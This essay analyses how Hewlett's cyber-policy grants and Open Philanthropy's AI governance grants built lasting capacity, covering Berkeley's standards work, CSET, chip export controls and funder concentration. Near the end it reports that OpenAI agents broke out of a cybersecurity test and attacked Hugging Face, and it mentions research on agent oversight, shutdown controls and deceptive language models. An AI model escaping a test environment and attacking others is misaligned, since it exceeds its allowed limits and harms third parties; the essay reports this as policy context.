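Some interviewees thought Hewlett had made the think tanks' problem worse. They told Informing Change that Hewlett's large early grants may have put off other funders, who could have assumed the field did not need their money. They thought more foundations might have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the beginning.

Hewlett's presence could well have discouraged other funders. A foundation considering a grant of $200,000 a year would have added only two percent to Hewlett's annual $10 million, and could easily have decided that the money would matter more elsewhere. Hewlett would also have known most of the good applicants already, so a newcomer would have been unsure what it could contribute.

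Hewlett wanted other funders to join. Soon after the 2017 renewal, its president, Larry Kramer, said publicly, "We would love more company on that journey." But Hewlett had already chosen the field's main institutions by then, and a foundation that joins at that stage has much less influence over the plan than one that helps write it.

Some major foundations may also have stayed out of cyber policy for the same reasons they had left nuclear policy. Inside Philanthropy pointed out that several had cut their national security funding after the Cold War, long before Hewlett made its first cyber grant, and that few had come back. Informing Change thought it had made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will risk money on work whose effects are uncertain and hard to measure.

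It is still unclear how many funders Hewlett discouraged, because the interviewees were guessing at other people's motives. The best evidence would come from foundations that had considered cyber policy and decided against it. But a funder entering a new field can easily guard against discouraging others by inviting two or three of them to help plan the first grants. It would start more slowly and have less control, which would have bothered Karnofsky more than Hewlett.

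Some money for cybersecurity arrived later, mostly for practical help. In June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million for university clinics, where students help charities, city governments and other organisations protect their computer systems. The Common Good Cyber Fund, described in the Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund Evaluation Framework and Grantee Reporting Metrics Guide* (2026), supports cybersecurity organisations to help them sustain their technical work. Both are good signs for the wider field, but neither helps think tanks pay for work such as analysing encryption law.

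### The Berkeley centre after Hewlett

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity was still publishing research on AI policy in February 2026, more than two years after Hewlett left. The center's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023) dates the start of its AI Security Initiative to five years earlier, when Hewlett's founding grant was still running. The grant funded research on possible future security threats, a purpose broad enough to include AI.

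Much of the AI team's work concerns standards. According to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), its researchers advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. In early 2023 Jessica Newman, who directs the AI programme, published a companion guide that NIST added to its online resources.

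The team then wrote more specific advice for companies that train the most powerful models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) told developers to decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and to check for those risks before each major decision to continue. It also suggested that they increase the computing power used in training no more than about threefold at a time, and test the model after each increase. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take at least five steps.

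In February 2026 the centre extended this advice to AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page document that sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from systems a person controls directly to those the user only observes. For the top two levels, the document recommends emergency shutdown controls and detailed logs of agents' actions. It also advises developers to treat an agent as untrusted and keep it in a closely monitored environment if they cannot see its reasoning well enough.

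Five of the six people who wrote the 2026 document had also worked on the 2025 one. This overlap matters more for durable capacity than the documents themselves, because it suggests that the centre has kept a small team together since Hewlett left. But an author list is only a rough guide to staffing, since some authors may work part-time or also work for other organisations.

The team's influence is harder to judge. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity reported that several companies and government agencies had adopted Newman's guide, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development listed the team's advice for developers in a catalogue of AI tools. The centre's advice is voluntary, and neither fact shows that it caused a leading AI company to delay a model or make it safer.

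#### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy paid for some of the AI work, but gave much less than Hewlett's founding grant. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2021) lists $25,000 for AI standards in July 2021. More support followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024) records a later $200,000, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024) lists another $713,000 for related work at a separate nonprofit.

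The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, supported the AI Policy Hub, a fellowship for Berkeley graduate students that began in 2022. The centre ran it with CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Fellows studied subjects such as deception by language models and the testing of software used as evidence in criminal trials. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* reports 18 fellows in three cohorts and 11 faculty advisers. It describes the cohorts in the past tense, so the fellowship may have ended.

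The centre has other supporters for its wider work. In 2023 it thanked Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and individual alumni, as well as Meta and three other companies, its partners in a study of cybersecurity in 2030. It also received part of Google's clinic money. The centre has shown that it can find other donors, and this mix is much healthier than dependence on Hewlett.

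It also creates a risk of capture, because Google and Meta build the kind of models that the centre's AI team writes standards for. The centre linked Google's gift to clinics and Meta's to the 2030 study, not to the AI standards. But a centre that relies on company money for some programmes could become reluctant to criticise those companies in others.

### MIT, Stanford and the think tanks

MIT and Stanford each received the same founding sum as Berkeley. Informing Change's summary did not report on the three universities separately, so the general confidence about academic programmes is weak evidence about the centres at MIT and Stanford. Berkeley may have been the best of the three at finding new donors. Hewlett made an exploratory grant to Stanford's Hoover Institution in 2026, but a grant to one part of the university doesn't show that the centre Hewlett funded there in 2014 is still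 doing well.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the think tanks Hewlett chose as lasting centres of cyber policy, is more than a century old and works on many subjects. It would survive the loss of a cyber grant, but its managers could move money and staff to other subjects. To a funder building a field, whether the institution survives matters less than whether anyone there still works on cyber policy.

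The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, received the same kind of support from Hewlett. It could reach conservative policymakers who distrusted many of the programme's earlier grantees. If R Street dropped its cyber work for lack of money, the field would lose a few researchers, and the remaining experts would find it harder to get Republicans to listen.

The CyberPeace Institute was more exposed than either, because it was new and existed specifically to deal with cyberattacks. Its cap on any one donor's share of the budget also limited how much the institute could lose when Hewlett left.

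### How much AI governance capacity came from the programme

The clearest example is Berkeley's AI team. Hewlett paid to set up the centre, and other donors later paid for much of its AI work. The three Open Philanthropy grants with known amounts, including the one to the separate nonprofit, total $938,000, about a sixteenth of Hewlett's founding grant. Open Philanthropy could support this work fairly cheaply because the centre already had an office, a director and contacts in government.

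Both funders can reasonably claim some credit for the same researchers. Some of those researchers might have found jobs at Berkeley without Hewlett, because Open Philanthropy had helped start the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. But that centre focused on technical research, so it was less suited to writing standards.

Hewlett's other direct contributions to AI governance include part of the early support for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depended far more on Open Philanthropy, and the new AI courses at Florida A&M. This is little AI governance capacity for $157 million in grants. Hewlett was trying to build a different field, so this is hardly a failure, but presenting the whole Cyber Initiative as an early investment in AI policy would be misleading.

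The programme's largest contribution may be the later policy work of students trained at the universities it funded, which does not appear in grant records. For example, a student who learned about encryption and surveillance law at one of those universities in 2018 could be advising a senator on AI today.

Hewlett's return to the field in 2026 will make the programme's legacy harder to measure. Sugarman knows many of the people the Cyber Initiative funded, and some of their organisations are obvious candidates for the new $100 million. If a think tank that struggled after 2023 gets another Hewlett grant, its survival will no longer show that it could manage without Hewlett.

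## What Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants built

When Hewlett left cyber policy, its grantees had to find other money or shrink. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantees have never had to do this, because their main funder stayed and its budget kept growing. So their survival so far is weaker evidence of durability than the Berkeley centre's survival after 2023.

### Four tests of durable capacity

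Durable capacity is what continues when the first funder reduces or ends its support. Until that happens, an outsider has to estimate whether a grantee would last. Four tests help:

1. The organisation still operates.
2. It has several independent funders, so that no single one could close it by leaving.
3. Its people, including those who have moved on, hold posts from which they can influence AI policy.
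4. Officials, legislators or companies use its work when they make decisions.

The first test is easy to check and the fourth is very hard. An organisation can fail the first and still pass the third if its staff go on to good jobs elsewhere. None of the tests measures whether the influence does any good, so a think tank that persuaded a government to adopt a harmful law would pass all four.

| Grantee | Still operates | Independent funders | People in relevant posts | Work used in decisions |
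|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Yes | A growing list, but Open Philanthropy has given most of the money | Strong, including the White House and Congress | Regular testimony; influence on chip export controls is plausible |
| Horizon Institute | Yes | Some, mostly through donor-advised funds that hide the giver | Strong, by its own figures | Likely, but fellows' work rarely leaves a public trace |
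| RAND's technology policy centre | RAND is secure; the centre is less so | RAND has many; the centre's own mix is unclear | Strong | RAND helped with an executive order that a later president revoked |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Yes | Unclear | Strong, in companies and the British government | Hard to trace |
| Wilson Center's AI seminars | No | Federal money as well as grants | Unclear | Unclear |
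| Future of Humanity Institute | No, closed in 2024 | Several | Strong, through former staff | Mostly indirect |

Every surviving grantee has strong staff but a weaker range of funders. This is roughly what one would expect when a donor looked for talent first and could cover most of an organisation's budget alone.

Neither of the two organizations that closed did so mainly for lack of money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it did some of the earliest academic work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was one of its largest donors. But the institute belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which in 2020 stopped it from raising funds or hiring. It closed in April 2024.

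GovAI began inside the same institute and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had helped to start it, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. The Oxford institute has since closed, so a funder that counted only surviving grantees would miss the people and the successor organisation that the grants left behind.

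In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center, a federally chartered research institution in Washington, to cut its work to the minimum the law required, and most of its staff were soon out of work or on leave. Another private donor could hardly have prevented that. RAND had a similar but milder setback when Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked the executive order on AI that it had helped the Biden administration with. The order had lasted about 15 months.

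Each of these losses happened because a host or government changed its mind, and having more donors does little to prevent that.

### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET is the best case to examine closely, because both funders supported it and it is unusually well documented. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start it at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the decision.

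Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, but it couldn't foresee which actions would help because so much would depend on details. It therefore funded good advisers before it knew what advice they should give. It wanted policymakers to understand the benefits and dangers of AI, and it thought this team was "uniquely well-positioned" to help them.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in private conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It also liked that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included a former CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a former head of cyber planning at the Pentagon's policy office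 and a retired chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, who became director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

The funder described the grant as an excellent bet "within our 'hits-based' framework". It also listed what could go wrong:

- Nobody might yet know enough about advanced AI to give useful advice.
- CSET might draw attention to AI too early and cause harmful regulation.
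- Matheny might leave, in which case Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

#### Growth after the founder left

Matheny did leave for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy increased its support. It had added $8 million in general support that January, while he was still in charge, and in August recommended another $38.9 million over three years. The three grants total about $102 million. CSET reported the last increase as $42 million, but agreed that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 was more than $100 million.

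By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Dewey Murdick, the data scientist who succeeded Matheny, led it until September 2025, when Toner became interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET is now on its third leader and no longer depends on its founder, so the funder's most specific worry in 2019 turned out not to matter much.

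Open Philanthropy put more than three-fifths as much into this one think tank as Hewlett spent on its entire cyber programme.

Open Philanthropy could instead have spent the $102 million on more than 500 fellows, at the first Technology Policy Fellowship class's cost of about $191,000 a person. Fellowships and think tanks are not direct substitutes, because a fellow usually leaves after a year or two, while a think tank can keep a team on one subject for much longer. But a funder that believed in talent above all would at least have had to consider paying for fellows instead.

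#### Hewlett's part

The Hewlett Foundation joined as a funder ten months after the founding grant. The foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year, $2 million grant in November 2019 for a programme called CyberAI. The programme would study how powerful AI might affect cybersecurity, including how attackers and defenders might use it and how accidents might happen in cyber operations. CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research* announced that Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written a book on cybersecurity and international politics, would lead it.

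In March 2022 Hewlett renewed its support for CSET with $3 million, which brought its total to $5 million. By then it counted CSET among its anchor think tanks, according to Informing Change. The renewal ran until March 2025, more than a year after the Cyber Initiative closed.

Hewlett's $5 million was about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave, but it was a substantial sum for a programme inside an existing centre. That programme, CyberAI, is still one of CSET's research teams. In 2025 it published work on how AI affects cybersecurity and how quickly openly available models were catching up with the leading American ones.

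#### Alumni in government

In 2021 CSET reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress. Buchanan, whose career is the best documented, became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and then the White House's special advisor for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

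Both funders had paid for Buchanan's work, so both can cite him as a success. But before CSET existed, he already had a Georgetown post and a book with Oxford University Press, and Matheny had already held a senior intelligence job. Both men would probably have been candidates for government posts anyway, although a few years of studying AI policy full time may have made them better at those posts.

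Counting the people who worked at CSET can overstate how much expertise it added to the field. Several members of the founding team came from the government or the armed forces, so at first CSET mostly moved existing expertise from one Washington institution to another. It was more likely to create new expertise among its junior analysts, who had fewer other ways into the field. Little is public about how their careers compare with those of similar people whom CSET turned down.

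### The chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. People who credit CSET with a major policy success usually mean these controls.

CSET worked on the subject early. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) reviewed the existing restrictions two years before the new restrictions. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) discussed how the United States and its allies benefited from China's dependence on foreign chips. Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants, included Khan's data on chip supply chains in a 2020 list of work he had found helpful.

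Matheny, CSET's founder, also helped plan the controls once he was in government. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a 2022 breakfast where Matheny and a colleague, Tarun Chhabra, met Alan Estevez, who had just taken charge of export controls at the Commerce Department. They told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The government carried out the plan over the next six months.

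So CSET's research came before the policy, and a former CSET leader was present when the policy was made. That is better evidence of influence than most think tanks can offer. The evidence would be stronger if an official with no connection to CSET had said that the idea, or an important detail of it, came from a CSET paper.

CSET's own claims are more modest. Murdick wrote that "a few policy analysts at CSET" had contributed to a change in thinking before the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip-making and research in the United States and is separate from the export controls. He also acknowledged that people had known about the weaknesses in the chip supply chain for decades.

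Some form of export control was probably coming anyway. The trade war with China had begun under the first Trump administration. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the controls, and Republicans wanted to go further. CSET's contribution may have been to make the controls more precise, by showing which machines and chips China could not easily replace. That precision may have been very valuable, because a badly aimed control could cost American companies a lot of sales while barely slowing China down.

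#### Whether it was a good hit

Open Philanthropy had a particular reason to hesitate here, because the policy now most often associated with CSET is an attempt to preserve technological superiority. In 2019, Open Philanthropy shared the view that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which it distinguished from security. It feared that single-minded pursuit of superiority would make accidents and arms races more likely, and it hoped CSET would help officials take those dangers seriously.

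The Wire China reports that the controls set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths. Someone mainly worried about an arms race could reasonably count this as a harm.

Defenders can reply that the controls have worked as intended. In 2025 the CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen said that equipment restrictions still left China's chip-making significantly behind. Berger and Oehlsen think it is very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. They don't say this belief was a reason for the CSET grants, but they would presumably regard well-designed controls as a benefit.

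If CSET influenced the export controls, Open Philanthropy's grant was a hit by the size of its effect. Judging whether that effect was good requires settling an argument about China that the grant was never meant to settle. Funding advisers instead of a policy did not remove Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm, because the advisers, or the officials who listened to them, eventually had to choose a policy.

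### Who pays for CSET now

CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the center's donors by amount given, but doesn't state the period. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $10 million. Six others, including Hewlett, Google.org and the Musk Foundation, gave between $1 million and $10 million.

If the list covers everything since 2019 and Open Philanthropy gave $102 million, the ranges imply that the other named donors together gave between about $12 million and $66 million. Open Philanthropy's share would then be between about 60 and 90 percent, and CSET would have had great difficulty replacing that funding at short notice.

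Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the donor list in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The largest donors that year were the philanthropist Craig Falls and Google.org, with at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, Hewlett and two other foundations gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

Coefficient Giving may not have stopped funding CSET, since the list covers gifts made in 2025 and CSET may still have been spending an earlier grant. But the last of the large grants ran for three years from August 2021, and CSET expected its funding to last until 2025, so it is probably now finding out how much of its budget other donors will cover. The 2025 gifts could total as little as $2.5 million or far more, because the top category has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged almost $15 million a year.

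CSET was active in the meantime. In 2025 its staff testified to committees in both houses of Congress, and it published a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts related to AI. It also set up an advisory board, which Estevez joined after leaving government. In April 2026 Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. She was still interim director, seven months after taking over.

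The new mix of donors includes companies with a direct interest in the subjects CSET studies. Nvidia, whose chips the export controls restrict, gave less than $15,000, too little to matter. Google.org's gift is large enough that CSET would notice losing it.

### What a success with two funders shows

Either funder could cite CSET as a success for its model. Open Philanthropy found an exceptional leader, gave him more money than a cautious funder would have, and let him work out the details. Hewlett identified a gap between AI and cybersecurity research, paid for a team to fill it, and renewed the grant when the team did well.

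CSET's founding grant was less of a long shot than the hits-based label suggests. Matheny and his colleagues had long records in government. They planned to track technology in other countries, write reports and briefings with practical options for officials, and train people for policy jobs. A strategic funder could have written a similar proposal and chosen measures of progress, such as the number of staff who moved into government. The chance that CSET would produce competent reports must have been well over half. It was uncertain whether anyone would act on the reports and whether doing so would be a good idea.

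The main difference was scale. Camber, Hewlett's evaluator in 2016, had doubted whether any institution could absorb an eight-figure grant so early in a field's development. CSET absorbed a much larger one and had more than 50 staff within three years. The universities had to fit their grants around existing departments, while CSET could hire people directly into jobs designed for the work. Camber was probably right about universities but too pessimistic about new organisations with experienced managers.

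MATS, a training scheme that began as a student side project, is a better example of a long shot. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019 with a $250,000 grant. The founding grant to CSET was 220 times as large. MATS now takes around 100 scholars per cohort and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

MATS is mainly a technical programme, and Coefficient Giving picked it as an example because it had succeeded. Still, the contrast shows that hits-based giving covers at least two quite different activities: spreading small sums among unproven people, and making a very large commitment to people whose ability nobody doubts. Hewlett was capable of both, but it had no donor willing to spend $55 million on a single think tank before anyone else had funded it.

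Hewlett's smaller grant may have mattered more than you would expect from its size. It gave CSET a second funder with a different view of the field and no special commitment to transformative AI. Hewlett was still giving in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's name was not on the list of funders.

### Dependence on one donor

A grantee with one donor is in a weak position even if the donor is reliable. If the donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that it stays for five years is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. With three such donors, any one of which could keep the organisation open, the chance that at least one stays is about 93 percent. This assumes that donors leave for unrelated reasons, which was not the case in 2022.

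FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Its Future Fund started in February 2022 and within months had committed well over $100 million to projects concerned with the long-term future, including AI. This gave AI governance organisations a second very large donor until FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. The bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money that some grantees had already received.

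That same year, Meta's shares, the source of much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value. Neither donor caused the other's losses, but both fortunes came from technology investments, which fell together. Open Philanthropy invited stranded FTX grantees to apply for funding, while pausing most new longtermist commitments to reconsider its standards. The invitation helped the grantees who succeeded, but it left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and his wife.

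Grantees had another warning in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller areas, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the possible welfare of digital minds. It did not withdraw from AI governance as a whole, but it was unwilling to support some right-of-centre AI policy groups. Grantees in the areas it dropped had not necessarily failed. Their donors had reconsidered what they wanted to support, which can happen even when a grantee gets a good evaluation.

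Coefficient Giving has responded by looking for other donors. Its staff for this work grew from two to ten people in 2025, and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled.

More donors would make a sudden loss of money less likely. But if they all give through Coefficient Giving, the same program officers would still choose the grantees, and an organisation they reject would have no more options than before. To pass the second test properly, a grantee needs funders who make their own decisions, such as Hewlett, the members of Humanity AI or Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk through his own grant process.

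Staff may be harder to keep than funding. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Three of its longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025. Coefficient Giving was pleased that there were now more places to do such work, but said it needed to rebuild its own research. Smaller nonprofits presumably find it even harder to compete. If their best analysts move to AI companies, they will still hold relevant posts but won't be independent of the businesses that governments want to regulate.

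### How much money there is now

By one estimate, Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants were about $400 million in 2025 and will be about $1 billion in 2026. Both figures cover much more than governance, including technical research, training and other work on catastrophic risks.

The 2025 figure is the sum of 226 grants that Coefficient Giving lists publicly. The list is probably incomplete, because Coefficient Giving says that its technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants, worth $157 million, which would leave at most about 25 for governance, training and everything else. If the $400 million is still about right, those other areas shared roughly $243 million, but no public breakdown shows how much of that went to governance.

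The $1 billion estimate is much less certain. It would roughly equal what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. However, Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and the estimate was made several months after that warning.

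Other funders are growing too. The same estimate lists $60 million in 2025 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $35 million from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $30 million from the Swiss foundation Macroscopic. The projections for 2026 are $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025. The Longview projection is double its result for the first half of the year.

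A standard measure of concentration gives a rough idea of what has changed. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total, so a field with four equal funders scores 4 and a field with one funder scores 1.

| | Total from the funders listed | Coefficient Giving's share | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $550 million | 72% | 1.8 |
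| 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | 56% | 2.6 |

If the forecasts are right, the field will go from having the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized funders to having the equivalent of between two and three. Some money may appear twice in these totals because a few of the funders give to each other. The list also leaves out Hewlett and Humanity AI, which are small beside Coefficient Giving but may matter more to governance organisations than to technical ones. Much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies, so a fall in their share prices could affect several donors at once, as in 2022.

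### The demands of 2026

Governments and companies needed outside help with AI far more in 2026 than when Open Philanthropy began. Two cases give some idea of who was ready to provide it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had each published an account of the incident on the same day. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Redwood studies how to keep control of systems that may not be trustworthy.

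Few people could have investigated such an attack at short notice. The work required experience of testing advanced models and enough independence for outsiders to take the findings seriously. Philanthropy helped provide both, though Open Philanthropy's share of the credit is only partly clear. It supported Redwood from its early days. Berger and Oehlsen also praise METR's work on company safety policies, but they include it in a list of which they had funded "some but not all", so the list doesn't establish whether they funded that work.

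METR and Redwood are also mainly technical organisations, so a funder that had supported only policy research would have had nobody to send. The governance grants matter more at the next stage, when legislators decide whether to make companies report such incidents and let outsiders investigate them.

State laws are a more direct test of governance capacity. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, its law on safety practices at large AI developers. Before the legislature passed it, a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wrote a report on how to regulate the most advanced models. The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

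Hewlett's cyber programme had supported all three institutions. It is hard to give the programme much credit, since Li and Chayes were leading computer scientists and Cuéllar had been a justice of California's Supreme Court. But governors turn to large, established institutions for this kind of advice, which somewhat supports Hewlett's decision to make its first grants to them.

Open Philanthropy's network was closer to the campaign for SB 53. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. Berger and Oehlsen listed it alongside METR's policy work, but they had funded only some of the work on that list, so their approval of the bill doesn't show that they funded the people who wrote it.

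CSET addressed the related question of whether states should be free to pass such laws at all. When Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI in 2025, three CSET analysts argued publicly that it would harm American innovation and national security. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, a margin so large that any single think tank is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

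CSET also prepared for a problem a year before it became urgent. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research, a subject it thought policymakers were barely discussing. Experts there disagreed strongly, and CSET tried to work out which further evidence would settle their disagreements. Teles and Schmitt would want an evaluator to look for this kind of early work, because a group that had waited for public demand could not have done it.

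### What would have happened without the grants

Without Open Philanthropy, CSET would almost certainly not have opened in 2019 at anything like its actual size, because Hewlett's first $2 million would have paid for only a small team.

The case for crediting the grants weakens at each further step. Congress had created its national commission on AI before CSET existed, so officials were already looking for advice and would have got some elsewhere. Older think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies could have hired a few of the same analysts. Someone would probably have restricted chip exports to China at some point, and nobody can know what the Biden administration would have done without Matheny.

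The uncertainty builds up quickly. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that CSET would not have existed without the founding grant, a 40 percent chance that its research and people changed the export controls in some important way, and a 60 percent chance that the change was for the better. Multiplying the three gives about a 22 percent chance that the grant improved the controls, and the same method gives about a 14 percent chance that it made them worse. Other people would choose different figures, and little in the public record could prove them wrong.

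The field as a whole is even harder to assess, because the more of a field one donor funds, the less there is to compare its grants with. In 2014, Hewlett could compare its cybersecurity work with independent work by universities, companies, the military and the intelligence agencies. By 2020, very little AI governance work was outside Open Philanthropy's reach, so there are few unfunded organisations to serve as a comparison.

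Open Philanthropy could reduce the uncertainty a little by publishing any forecasts its staff made for CSET, GovAI and the Oxford institute. Readers could then see whether the results were better or worse than the funder expected when it knew only the people and their plans.
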